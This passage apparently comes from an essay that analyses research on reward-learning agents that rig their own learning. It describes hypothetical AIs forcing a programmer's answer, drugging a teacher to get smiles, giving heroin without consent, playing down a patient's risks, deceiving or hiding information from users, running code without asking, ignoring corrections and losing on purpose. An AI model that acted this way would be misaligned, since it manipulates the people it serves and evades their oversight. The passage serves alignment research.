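Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history. In the uninfluenceable version of the example of the child with independent parents, the four environments stay equally likely, but each one determines a mixture of the original reward functions.

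| Environment | New reward function |
|---|---|
| BB | 3/2 × banker − 1/2 × doctor |
| BD | 1/2 × banker + 1/2 × doctor |
| DB | 1/2 × banker + 1/2 × doctor |
| DD | 3/2 × doctor − 1/2 × banker |

If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and the average of their mixtures is the banker function, as under the original process. The other three histories work the same way.

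Each mixture starts with half of each function. Each parent who would say "banker" adds 1/2 of the banker function and subtracts 1/2 of the doctor function, and each parent who would say "doctor" does the reverse. In BB, both parents would say "banker", which gives 3/2 of the banker function and −1/2 of the doctor function. A child that asks only the mother doesn't know what the father would have said, but on average his adjustment makes no difference. The general proof builds the mixtures one turn at a time, adding an adjustment for every series of actions the agent could have taken.

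The result can be an odd set of goals that a designer would have no reason to choose for their own sake. In BB, the new function gives 3/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 1 = 14.5, and a doctor's reward counts against the child. In DD, it gives 3/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 10 = −3.5. The two mixed environments give 5.5 each, so the average over all four is 5.5, the same as for the original process.

*Learning and manipulating learning* points out that the construction may also need environments that the agent knows are impossible. The proof treats an environment's responses to different actions as independent. Even if the child knew from the start that its parents agree, the construction would give BD and DB a probability of 1/4 each. This doesn't change what the child can expect to observe, because the child only ever asks one parent.

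In 2021 Armstrong described another uninfluenceable version, which keeps the ordinary reward functions. A ghost has already decided which career the child should take, and it possesses whichever parent the child asks. This leaves only two possible environments, one for each career the ghost might have chosen. If both are equally likely, each parent is as likely to give each answer as before.

The theorem doesn't make an unriggable process any safer. The original process and its replacement give every policy the same value, so the agent behaves the same way under both. The child still asks the nearer parent, and the chess agent still swaps its reward functions and loses on purpose. The theorem only shows that the same behaviour would also be right for an agent honestly learning about a different, possibly very strange, set of goals.

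### How new information breaks the balance

The ghost and the independent parents are equivalent only until the child learns something else. *Reward function learning* illustrates this with a robot that can ask either an adult or an infant which of two chores to do. The infant answers at random, and the robot accepts the first answer it gets. If the adult is equally likely to want either chore, the process is unriggable.

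Now suppose the robot finds out in advance that the adult wants it to cook. If its weight on cooking stays at 1/2, asking the adult will predictably raise it to 1. If the weight has already moved to 1, asking the infant will lower it to 1/2 on average. Whatever weight the robot starts with, at least one of these questions will change it in a predictable direction.

Armstrong returned to this point in 2021 with an example in which a child finds a parent's diary. If the mother's diary raises her probability of saying "banker" to 0.8, the father's stays at 0.5, and their answers are still independent, the probability of BD is now 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and that of DB is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Asking the mother instead of the father now raises the expected banker weight by 0.3, which is worth 2.7 to the child. The ghost's diary would change both parents' expected answers equally, so the child would still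 have no reason to prefer asking one of them.

If the child could find the mother's diary, its learning process was never strictly unriggable, because the definition has to hold from every point in the episode, including after the child reads the diary. A process can therefore be unriggable but influenceable only by coincidence, either because the agent never learns anything that would upset the balance or because everything it learns keeps both kinds of disagreement equally likely. Armstrong concluded that a process that stays unriggable whatever extra information the agent receives must be uninfluenceable.

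### Choosing the worse option under every reward function

A riggable process can lead an agent to do something that is worse under every one of its possible reward functions. For example, the child accepts a penalty of 1 to ask its mother.

| Action | Banker function | Doctor function | Function that counts afterwards | Score by the child's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
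| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both functions, yet the child would still ask the mother for any penalty below 9.

The idea first appeared in a 2018 post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, where a commenter offered a more disturbing example. A designer wants an agent to ask a person before acting, so every reward function the agent might learn gives more for asking than for acting without permission. If the agent gives the person heroin, it will see the person's ecstasy and learn a function that gives 5 for giving heroin and 7 for asking. If it asks first, the person will say no, and it will learn a function that gives −1 for giving heroin and 1 for asking. Both functions favour asking, but the agent gives the heroin because it would get 5 for doing so and only 1 for asking.

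Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy does this when another policy would score higher under every reward function the agent might learn, whatever the agent observes.

An agent can't behave this way if its expected weights are the same under every policy. Suppose policy X is sure to beat policy Y under both the banker function and the doctor function. For each function, pick a score between X's worst result and Y's best. Average the two scores using the expected weights, which are the same for X and Y. The value of X must be above this average and the value of Y below it, so the agent prefers X.

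Armstrong and colleagues state the result for every unriggable process. But their definition compares average reward functions instead of separate weights, which leaves a gap when some reward functions are mixtures of others. In the following example, an agent goes left or right, and then a fair coin determines which of four reward functions counts.

| Course of events | *R*₁ | *R*₂ | *R*₃ | *R*₄ | Function that counts |
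|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, heads | 0 | 22 | 11 | 11 | *R*₁ |
| Left, tails | 22 | 0 | 11 | 11 | *R*₂ |
| Right, heads | −1 | −1 | 10 | −12 | *R*₃ |
| Right, tails | −1 | −1 | −12 | 10 | *R*₄ |

In every row, *R*₁ + *R*₂ equals *R*₃ + *R*₄, so the average reward function is the same whether the agent goes left or right, and the process counts as unriggable. Every function gives left a higher score than right however the coin lands, but the agent goes right because it expects 10 from going right and 0 from going left. This can't happen with just the banker and doctor functions, or with any set in which no function is a mixture of the others.

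### The relabelling theorem

The child doesn't sacrifice anything if there is no penalty for asking the mother, even though it can still rig the result. Armstrong and colleagues therefore consider what would happen if the same process led to different reward functions. This change, which they call a relabelling, replaces each reward function with another and keeps the weights the same, and any mixture of the old functions becomes the same mixture of the new ones.

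Their theorem says that a learning process is riggable exactly when some relabelling makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. (One direction relies on the previous result, so it has the same gap.) For the child that is certain of BD, these replacements are enough:

| Action | Replacement for the banker function | Replacement for the doctor function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 1 | −1 |
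| Ask the father | 2 | 0 |

Asking the father scores 1 more than asking the mother under both functions. But asking the mother leads to the first function and a score of 1, while asking the father leads to the second and a score of 0, so the child asks the mother. The general proof uses the last point at which the agent can rig the result. It takes two actions at that point that lead to different expected mixtures and constructs similar rewards for them.

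The new functions reward the child for consulting a particular parent, regardless of career, and serve only to make the sacrifice happen. The theorem shows that harmful reward functions exist for every riggable process, but not that a designer is likely to use them. For example, if the banker and doctor functions both gave 10 whatever the child did, the child would gain nothing by choosing which parent to ask. How much a riggable process matters in practice depends on how far apart the rewards are and how much reward the agent must give up to influence the result.

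The word "certainty" also matters in these results. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* points out that a well-behaved agent may choose a policy that looks worse on average under every reward function. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely to be correct, and an agent can find out which one is and then pursue it, scoring 1 under the correct function and −2 under the other. Under either function alone, this policy averages 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−2) = −0.5, compared with 0 for doing nothing. But the agent is right to choose it, because it always scores 1 under the function that turns out to be correct.

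### What behaviour can't reveal

An observer can't tell from an agent's behaviour alone whether its learning process is riggable. For any learning process, there is a single reward function that gives each history the same score as the agent's own formula. An agent with this fixed function would behave in exactly the same way, but its learning process would be uninfluenceable because the agent would have nothing to learn.

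The child that accepts a penalty to ask its mother, for instance, behaves just like an agent with a fixed reward of 9 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father, and that agent is not irrational. The child's choice looks like a mistake only to someone who knows that the 9 and the 1 come from two different reward functions, both of which favour asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say that they are judging the learning process, not the agent's behaviour.

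An uninfluenceable learning process isn't necessarily a good one. As *Reward function learning* notes, a process that never changes its weights is uninfluenceable. So is one that finds out what the adult wants and rewards the opposite, or one that always follows the infant's random answer, provided that answer was settled in advance.

*Learning and manipulating learning* gives a subtler case, based on the riddle of the two guards. An agent asks one of the guards at random whether people prefer cake or death, without first checking which guard tells the truth. If the guard says "cake", either he is truthful and people prefer cake, or he is lying and they prefer death. The agent has learned something real about the world without manipulating anyone. But it assumes the answer is true, so if it asked the liar, it will make cakes for people who prefer death.

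## Is an agent that treats its reward as an unknown fact immune?

An agent can't rig its learning about a fact that was settled before it began to act. In an assistance game, the human and the machine share one reward function that only the human knows, so the machine's reward seems to be such a fact. In 2020 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that a machine that plays this game optimally won't rig its learning. Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, and the two continued the discussion in the comments.

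### Shah's argument

In the game, one reward function is true and the machine has a prior over which one it is. The optimal policy has the highest expected reward under that prior:

value of a policy = Σ P(*R*) × [ Σ P(history | policy, *R*) × reward of that history under *R* ]

The outer sum runs over reward functions and the inner one over complete histories. By Bayes' rule, the same value can be written as

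Σ P(history | policy) × [ Σ P(*R* | history) × reward of that history under *R* ]

This has the same form as the formula the child used to rank its policies, but the child's designer wrote P(*R* | history) in a table. In the assistance game, P(*R* | history) follows from the prior and from how the human would behave if each reward function were true. It therefore obeys conservation of expected evidence, so no policy can push it in a chosen direction on average. Shah concludes that a policy that rigs the learning can't be optimal.

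The cake or death example shows the difference. Suppose the programmer knows which function is correct and answers honestly, unless the agent forces them to say "death". As before, the agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each function starts with probability 1/2.

| What the agent does | Value if it believes whatever the programmer says | Value if it updates by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
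| Asks honestly | 2 | 2 |
| Forces the programmer to say "death" | 3 | 1.5 |

A programmer forced to say "death" says it whichever reward function is correct, so a Bayesian agent learns nothing from the answer. Its probabilities stay at 1/2 and three deaths have an expected value of 1.5, so it does better by asking without forcing the answer. It also has no reason to avoid a question whose answer it can predict, because its probabilities already reflect that answer.

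Shah traces rigging to a split between an agent's controller, which chooses actions, and its estimator, which infers the reward function from what happens. If designers train the controller but leave the estimator fixed, the controller will tend to find actions that lead the estimator to a reward function that is easy to maximise. This can happen only if the estimator is badly calibrated or the controller has information that the estimator lacks.

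If the estimator treats every answer as honest, but the controller has learned by trial and error that threats produce the answer "death", the agent has a reason to make threats. If both parts assumed that the programmer always answers honestly, the agent would expect a threat to change nothing. If both accounted for the threats, a forced answer wouldn't count as evidence. The child on the grid fits Shah's description, since the researchers fixed the table of weights and trained only the route.

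Shah's remedy is to train the whole system to maximise expected reward under the prior, which is roughly like training the estimator and the controller together. At the optimum, the controller then has no information that the estimator lacks. A system trained by trial and error on real people, with a fixed rule for interpreting what they say, doesn't meet this condition, even if its designers call the task an assistance game.

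### Armstrong's replies

The exchange began with *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, a post in which Armstrong argued that a prior is of little use by itself. The hard part is deciding how to update it, because observations don't reveal preferences without some assumption that connects the two.

His example is a person who keeps going back to a restaurant for Sichuan hot pot. This is normally good evidence that they like it, but not if they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant. Suppose someone who likes hot pot would go back 80% of the time and someone who doesn't would go back 10% of the time. A return visit then raises the probability that the person likes it from 1/2 to about 0.89. If debtors go back 90% of the time whatever their tastes, a debtor's return visit leaves the probability at 1/2. The designer has to supply these percentages, or a way to learn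 them, before the agent can apply Bayes' rule.

Armstrong's warning about starting at 50-50 between cake and death and then believing the programmer applies here too. For believing the programmer to be a Bayesian update, the agent would have to be sure that even a threatened programmer says "death" only when death is correct. It would then expect a threatened programmer to say "death" half the time. But the agent in the example expects to hear "death" every time, so its beliefs about the programmer contradict its update rule.

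A second reply doesn't depend on any such mistake. Let *I*(cake) be 1 if the programmer says "cake" and 0 otherwise, and define *I*(death) in the same way. Now consider the single reward function

*R* = *I*(cake) × *R*(cake) + *I*(death) × *R*(death)

An agent that is certain of this function has nothing to learn about its reward. It still forces the programmer to say "death", because that earns 3. Every probability it uses is correct, yet it behaves just like an agent that rigs its learning.

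Armstrong uses hunger to argue that compound functions like this one are hard to exclude. People want food when they are hungry and not when they are full. An agent could handle this by switching between two reward functions, but it would behave in the same way if it maximised the single, ordinary goal "give this person food when they want it". Requiring the reward function to be fixed therefore rules out very little.

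The last reply concerns the assumption that the human knows the reward function. Armstrong supposes that a person would normally refuse heroin if asked beforehand, but say yes if asked after being given it. A machine that assumes people know what they want has to find a reward function that explains both answers. One candidate makes heroin bad for a person who is asked first and good for a person who is given it first. If the machine comes to treat this function as plausible, its best policy is to give the heroin without asking. The controller and the estimator have the same information, and neither misleads the other.

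Armstrong thinks Bayesian updating makes this worse. A cruder system could ignore what people say after someone has forced a drug on them. A Bayesian machine that assumes people know their own reward has to explain the answer they would give after the drug as soon as it can predict that answer, even if nobody ever takes the drug.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, suggested that an assistance game offers some protection, because a cooperative human can tell the machine in advance not to give them heroin. Armstrong agreed that this is slightly safer than learning from observation alone. But he expected the advantage to disappear for a machine capable enough to predict what the person would say in every situation. The result would then depend only on how the machine turns those predicted answers into a reward function.

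### What they agreed on

Shah accepted most of this. He replied that his point was only about rigging, given a fixed prior over reward functions, and that he wasn't claiming that writing down an assistance game makes a machine safe. He agreed that a complicated enough reward function can reproduce any behaviour, and that assuming people are rational would lead to very strange and probably unsafe conclusions.

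Shah discussed a related point later that year on AXRP (2020), a podcast about AI safety research. The host, Daniel Filan, said that a person acting perfectly on one reward function looks the same as a person doing exactly the worst thing under the opposite function. Shah agreed that a system would learn nonsense without further assumptions about people.

Armstrong added a note to the post saying that he had misunderstood Shah. He agreed that an agent can't rig its learning if the prior and the updates concern things truly beyond its influence. Armstrong and colleagues proved this result, which states that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

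So the optimal policy in an assistance game is immune to rigging, relative to the prior the designer chose. Whether this helps anyone depends on that prior and on the model of how people behave, and small errors in the model can matter a great deal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, examined an agent that slightly confuses what people want for its own sake with what they do to get it. Their example shows how much harm such a mistake can do even when the agent can't influence what it learns, though the example isn't an assistance game.

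The example has three states. An agent waits in an ordinary state worth 0, passes through an unpleasant preparatory step worth −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and then starts waiting again. Suppose the goal is worth 200 and a full cycle takes 100 steps on average, 98 of them spent waiting. Repeating the cycle then earns an average of (200 − 1)/100 = 1.99 per step.

Suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives the preparatory step 10, because people choose it so often. Under that function, repeating the cycle earns (200 + 10)/100 = 2.1 per step, while staying in the preparatory state earns 10. The agent therefore stays there forever and never reaches the goal. Under the true reward function it gets −1 per step, the lowest possible average. Marklund and colleagues also show that a common way of learning rewards from people's choices can produce this confusion,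 because people choose partly based on what they expect to happen next. Their theorem about severe harm covers only this small example, though they expect the problem to arise more widely.

### A reward for smiles

Koen Holtman wrote the comment, under *Learning and manipulating learning*, about the agent that would drug its teacher to get smiles. He was criticizing the definition of an uninfluenceable process, which this agent meets because its reward function never changes. He called the paper's mathematical approach most likely a dead end.

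Holtman thinks the definition needs further constraints. He suggests a model that separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment, so that a designer can remove the agent's incentive to influence it. He also warns that if people's answers can in fact change what the agent ought to do, a prior that rules this out must make some strange assumptions about the world, which could cause unsafe or very inefficient behaviour.

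The example shows that an "uninfluenceable" agent can still manipulate people. The formal property rules out only influence over which reward function counts, and the smile agent doesn't need to change that. It accurately pursues a bad reward function, a kind of failure that Shah also said his argument doesn't prevent.

The example helps show what a designer has to get right. Suppose smiles are evidence about the reward instead of the reward itself. The agent thinks its teacher is equally likely to want either of two tasks, and the teacher smiles 80% of the time at the right task and 20% of the time at the wrong one. A smile raises the probability that the agent has chosen correctly from 0.5 to 0.8. A drugged teacher smiles at both tasks, so a drugged smile leaves the probability at 0.5 and the agent gains nothing from the drug. Both designs are uninfluenceable, but the agent has a reason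 to drug the teacher only when smiles are the reward itself.

### Does an immune agent share what it knows?

An agent with a fixed, unknown reward function has the usual reason to accept free information, subject to the exceptions that Neth and others describe. But it may not always have a reason to share information. In most real tasks, the human and the machine each observe things that the other doesn't, and the best joint plan may let the human observe less.

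In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked whether a machine that fully shares a person's goals would ever interfere with what the person sees. They count an action as interference if it gives the person less information about the world than an otherwise equivalent action the machine could have taken.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software that lets programs run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions work with the user's other software, but the user doesn't. The assistant can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list. Suppose four versions are available and only one works. With the full list, the user has to guess and succeeds a quarter of the time. If the assistant hides the other three, the user always succeeds, so the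 best assistant hides true information.

A user who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the short list, because it shows which version works. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues distinguish interference by a single action from interference by a whole policy. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for the human and one for the assistant, in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. An assistant never needs to interfere at all if it knows nothing the human doesn't know, or if it can freely tell the human everything it knows, although real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

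These reassuring results assume that the human also plays optimally, which can require odd behaviour. For example, a user might have to choose between two computers for a job, one with an Intel processor and one with an AMD. The user cares slightly about the brand but much more about whether a computer is built around graphics chips, and neither of these is. Later, the assistant will have to choose between a graphics computer and an ordinary one for the user.

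If the assistant displays the computers honestly, the user's choice reveals only which brand they prefer. But if the assistant makes one computer look like a graphics computer, the choice reveals which type they prefer. Suppose the right brand is worth 1 now and the right type is worth 10 later. With the honest display, the user gets the right brand now and the assistant guesses the type later, for an average of 1 + 5 = 6. With the false display, the user gets the right brand half the time and the right type for certain, for an average of 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

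This assistant deceives the user to learn what they prefer, not to rig anything. In principle the user could prevent the deception by using the choice of brand as a code for the other preference, but nobody would do that without a prior agreement. Letting the user and assistant communicate freely removes the incentive to deceive. Emmons and colleagues add that an assistant with many decisions to make can't reasonably ask about each one.

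Human error gives an assistant another reason to hide information. Suppose a user is choosing between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. The user makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value. In the standard formula for such errors, the probability of choosing an option that is better by *d* is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)).

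With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, so the user chooses it 98.2% of the time and gets 3.93. With the manual, the user chooses correctly 73.1% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, and gets 3.86 on average. The assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual, even though it has no private information to pass on.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a user choosing among five products. The user could see one feature of each product. The assistant could see another feature of some of them and could hide products from the user. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products lowered the payoff. As it knew more, the best number of products to hide rose, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also wasted what the user knew about it. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding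 all but one product, which meant making the choice itself.

### Running code without asking

Private information can also stop a machine from deferring. In the original off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot unsure of its reward will let a rational human decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* attributes this to the robot in that game having no information that the human lacks. In its simplest counterexample, which involves deleting files, the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether a piece of code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

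| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which type of code it has. On version 1.0 the average payoff is −1, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is 2, so the human approves. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average.

The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Running old code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. When the assistant asks, the human knows that the code is new, and so refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. This is worth (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 on average. The average over old and new code is now 1.75. The assistant still sometimes runs old code on version 2.0, which a human who knew the type of code would have stopped.

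If the assistant could tell the human the type of code, it could go back to asking every time. The human would approve only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But partly improving communication may not help. The same paper constructs games in which adding one message to a limited set takes the assistant from always asking to almost never asking. Giving the assistant less information can also make it ask less often.

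In the general result, if the human knows everything the machine knows, there is an optimal plan in which the machine always defers. If the machine knows everything the human knows, including what the human wants, there is an optimal plan in which it never defers. Both results assume that the machine shares the human's reward function, and in that case the human loses nothing. But a person watching from outside would have trouble telling the machine that never defers from one that ignores the off switch because it has the wrong goals.

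### Consent, strawberries and heroin

In all these games, the true reward function stays the same. But what happens to people can change some of what they value, and in those cases an agent can influence its reward without any fault in how it learns.

Armstrong's example is medical consent. Suppose an operation is worth 5 to a patient who agrees to it and −10 to one who doesn't, and not operating is worth 0. If a machine explains the operation fairly, the patient agrees 40% of the time, so the expected value is 0.4 × 5 = 2. If it plays down the risks, the patient agrees 80% of the time, and the expected value rises to 4. The machine has no false beliefs, including its belief that the operation's acceptability depends on consent.

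The obvious repair is to count only genuine consent. Armstrong says in a footnote that the fundamental problem is then to define genuine consent and the acceptable ways to persuade someone. A designer who could define these would already have solved much of the original problem.

Tastes can also change. Armstrong imagines a person who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Most people wouldn't mind if a machine gently argued this person into trying some, but they would object strongly if it did the same with heroin. They also wouldn't want a machine that prevented every change of taste. Armstrong adds that arguing and forcing might be almost the same thing for an extremely capable machine. He concludes that designers have to build in human judgements about which changes are acceptable.

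Shah replied that in a single round of an assistance game, a person can't start out not wanting heroin and later want it, because the reward function is fixed for that round. If someone's wants do change this way in the real world, the policy that is optimal in the game may not be optimal for that person. He agreed that assistance games don't come close to solving the problem.

### Which of a person's selves should count?

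*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose rewards can change. At each step, the person is in some cognitive state, which covers their preferences, beliefs and moods. The machine's action can change this state as well as the outside world. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which can score any step, including steps the person went through in a different state. The designer has to decide which reward functions should count.

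The main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the machine shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob's original self rates each showing at −100, his later self rates each at +100, and both rate doing nothing at 0. If each showing is scored by Bob's view at the time, three showings are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the machine converts him. If only his final view counts, they are worth 300.

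Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what the machine should do under each if Bob starts out opposed to conspiracy theories. The machine looks three steps ahead, except under the objective that counts only the next step.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Advice for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Convert him | Pays for changing people into someone easier to please |
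| Final reward | The person at the end | Convert him | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | Can lock in early views |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the machine | Do nothing | Can't help people improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the machine must not alter how they develop | Do nothing | Often allows almost no action |
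| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Do nothing | Misses delayed harm and limits what the machine can do |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Someone has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Do nothing | Often allows only inaction |

Most of the table looks reassuring for Bob, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learns his preferences, the initial-reward objective keeps him one, even if he later begins to change his mind.

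Judging outcomes by what a person initially wants can also lead a machine to turn them into someone with different wants. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. A machine with the initial-reward objective would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would then dislike the life and rate every step of it at −10.

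Planning fewer steps ahead helps in some cases. With only two steps, the machine gains nothing by converting Bob, because −100 + 100 = 0. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a change that the machine can't undo. A machine that maximises real-time reward will cause the change if it looks far enough ahead and the person's average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it. But a short horizon can cause problems that a longer one avoids. A machine that considers only the next step will choose clickbait, which gets a good rating at first but makes users lose trust later.

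ParetoUD, their own proposal, lets the machine influence someone only if every possible self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as the result of the machine doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other policy can improve on for one possible self without making another worse off. This would allow a tutor to change a student's mind if all the student's possible selves approved. But a single objection is enough to rule a policy out, and in Bob's case that leaves only doing nothing.

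Armstrong's strawberries and heroin fit the same model. Suppose the first taste of either is worth −1 to a person who doesn't want it, and every later taste is worth 1 to the person they have become. With these numbers, any objective that recommends the strawberries also recommends the heroin. A fuller model could include the harm that many heroin users regret, but it still wouldn't distinguish strawberries from a drug whose users never regretted it. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure as Bob's can make the influence look welcome, so the structure alone may not show which objective is right.

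Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the machine already knows every reward function a person might have and how each action would change it. Such a machine has nothing left to learn about the person, and so no learning process to rig, but its designer still has to choose among the eight objectives. They doubt that any choice will be best in every situation, but they are cautiously optimistic because people generally help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.

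## Which designs remove the incentive, and at what cost?

A designer who has decided whose judgement should count still has to keep the agent from steering it. One approach is to derive the reward function from something the agent's actions can't affect. Another is to let those actions affect the reward function but score the agent so that it gains nothing from the change.

### What would have been in the envelope

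Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their own remedy with an envelope. If a designer tells a new agent to maximise the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't rig it, because it is already written. If the instruction is to maximise whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, the agent can write its own reward function. Their remedy is to tell the agent to maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still add its own note, but that note is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

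This method is counterfactual learning. The designer chooses a fixed default policy, such as staying switched off, and the agent treats as correct whatever reward function it would have learned by following that policy. For an environment μ, the probability of a reward function *R* is

P(*R* | μ) = Σ P(*h* | default policy, μ) · P(*R* | *h*),

where the sum runs over complete histories. The formula takes the histories that the default policy would produce in that environment and averages the weights that the original learning process gives at the end of them. The policy the agent really follows doesn't appear, so the new process is uninfluenceable even if the original was riggable.

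On the grid, the researchers' default policy was to walk east three times. This takes the agent to the mother and then into a wall, which ends the episode, so the reward function that counts is the one the mother would name. The standard agent follows whichever parent's answer it hears first.

| What the parents would say | What the counterfactual agent does | What it earns | Standard agent, by its own formula | Standard agent, by the mother's answer |
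|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Goes straight to the money | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | Goes straight to the stethoscope | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the mother | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| The same answer, "banker" or "doctor" at even odds | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The counterfactual agent doesn't have to carry out the default policy. If the mother's answer is already known, it asks neither parent. If the parents always agree, it asks the father, because he is nearer and his answer will match hers. It makes the longer trip to the mother only when the father's answer doesn't predict hers, and even then it gains just 0.1 more than it would by going straight to the money.

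The counterfactual agent looks better in these figures than it should, because the researchers built it to follow the mother's answer and also scored it by that answer. With a default policy of walking west, the same method would make the agent follow the father's answer. In the first row of the table, it would then head for the stethoscope and earn −0.1 by the mother's standard instead of 9.9. A default policy of going straight to the money involves asking nobody, so the weights would stay at 1/2 each and the agent would take the money whatever its parents thought. The designer therefore has to find a default policy of asking the right person in the right way.

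The agent must also estimate what people would have said in a situation that never arose. In the experiment, it starts with correct beliefs about the parents. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent could learn to make such estimates if people form their answers in a stable way that is the same in the real and imagined situations.

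Even a perfect estimate can lead the agent to ignore a genuine correction. Suppose a household robot's default policy is to stand in the kitchen and ask what to do, and the owner would then tell it to wash the plates. After a week, the owner sees that the washing is scraping off the glaze and tells the robot to stop. The robot carries on, because under the default policy the plates would still be intact and the owner would have had no complaint. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback of the method.

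### Wristbands at a concert

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate the same problem with a robot at a concert. The robot decides at the door which guests get an "18 and over" wristband, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the guests are adults, and a guest's appearance correctly indicates their age two times in three. The robot can also check a guest's ID, but it loses 1 for the inconvenience. A human later checks one guest in 100 and, if the wristband is wrong, corrects it and penalises the robot by 1. At the bar, the robot earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

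If the robot gave wristbands only to guests who looked old enough, it would earn about 0.5 per guest. It earns 0.99 by giving one to everybody, because each extra wristband leads to a sale and penalties are rare.

For the counterfactual repair, the designer picks always checking ID as the default policy. The robot now earns 1 for a drink if the guest would have had a wristband under that policy, and loses 1 otherwise. Only adults would have had one, so the robot gains nothing from extra wristbands. Actually checking every ID would score poorly, averaging −1 per guest, but here the policy only defines who should get a drink.

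Even after the repair, about a third of the people the robot serves are underage. It goes by appearance because a check lowers its reward by more than the information would raise it (the check subtracts 1). The managers also can no longer use wristbands to control whom it serves. If they take the wristband off an adult who has had too much to drink, the robot's reward for serving that person stays the same.

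Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the method isn't useful when people want real control over the agent, and they offer another for that purpose, the causal counterfactual. Serving a guest affects the robot's reward only if a human has checked that guest. The check ensures that the wristband is correct whatever the robot did at the door, so handing out extra ones doesn't help it. A check that finds no mistake leaves no trace, so the robot usually can't tell which guests were checked. But a guest with a wristband can't be a checked minor, so serving them can only raise the reward, and a guest without one can't be a checked adult, so serving them can only lower it. The robot therefore again serves guests according to their actual wristbands.

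This depends on human checks being random and undetectable to the robot. If the robot could recognise the guests nobody had checked, serving them would not affect its reward. A related method counts all of the robot's reward only when a human checks. The robot then acts as if a check were certain, so it would bet on one at any odds.

### Correcting the reward function by algebra

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make a riggable process unriggable by arithmetic alone. The designer again chooses a default policy and calculates the average reward function that the agent can expect if it follows this policy from the start. Whenever an action would change that average, the designer adds a correction that changes it back:

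correction after an action = average reward function before the action − expected average reward function after it

The process goes through the episode one turn at a time and adds each correction to whatever reward function the agent learns.

Suppose the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father is equally likely to say either word, and the default policy is to ask the mother. The average before the child acts is the banker function. If it asks the father, the expected average is half of each function, so the correction is 1/2 × banker − 1/2 × doctor. Adding this to the father's answer gives these results:

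| What the child hears | Corrected reward function | Score when banking gives 10 and medicine gives 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Banker" from the mother | Banker | 10 |
| "Banker" from the father | 3/2 × banker − 1/2 × doctor | 14.5 |
| "Doctor" from the father | 1/2 × banker + 1/2 × doctor | 5.5 |

The father's two results average 10, so the child can't gain by choosing whom to ask. But if he says "banker", a doctor's reward now counts against the child, which neither parent asked for. Counterfactual learning with the same default policy would ignore the father's answer, because it reveals nothing about the mother's.

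The correction fixes only the averages, so it is zero for the chess agent, which still loses on purpose. The designer also has to calculate each correction from the agent's predictions. If the child knows something about its father that the calculation leaves out, the child can expect one parent to lead to more reward than the other.

### Paying an agent to change its goals

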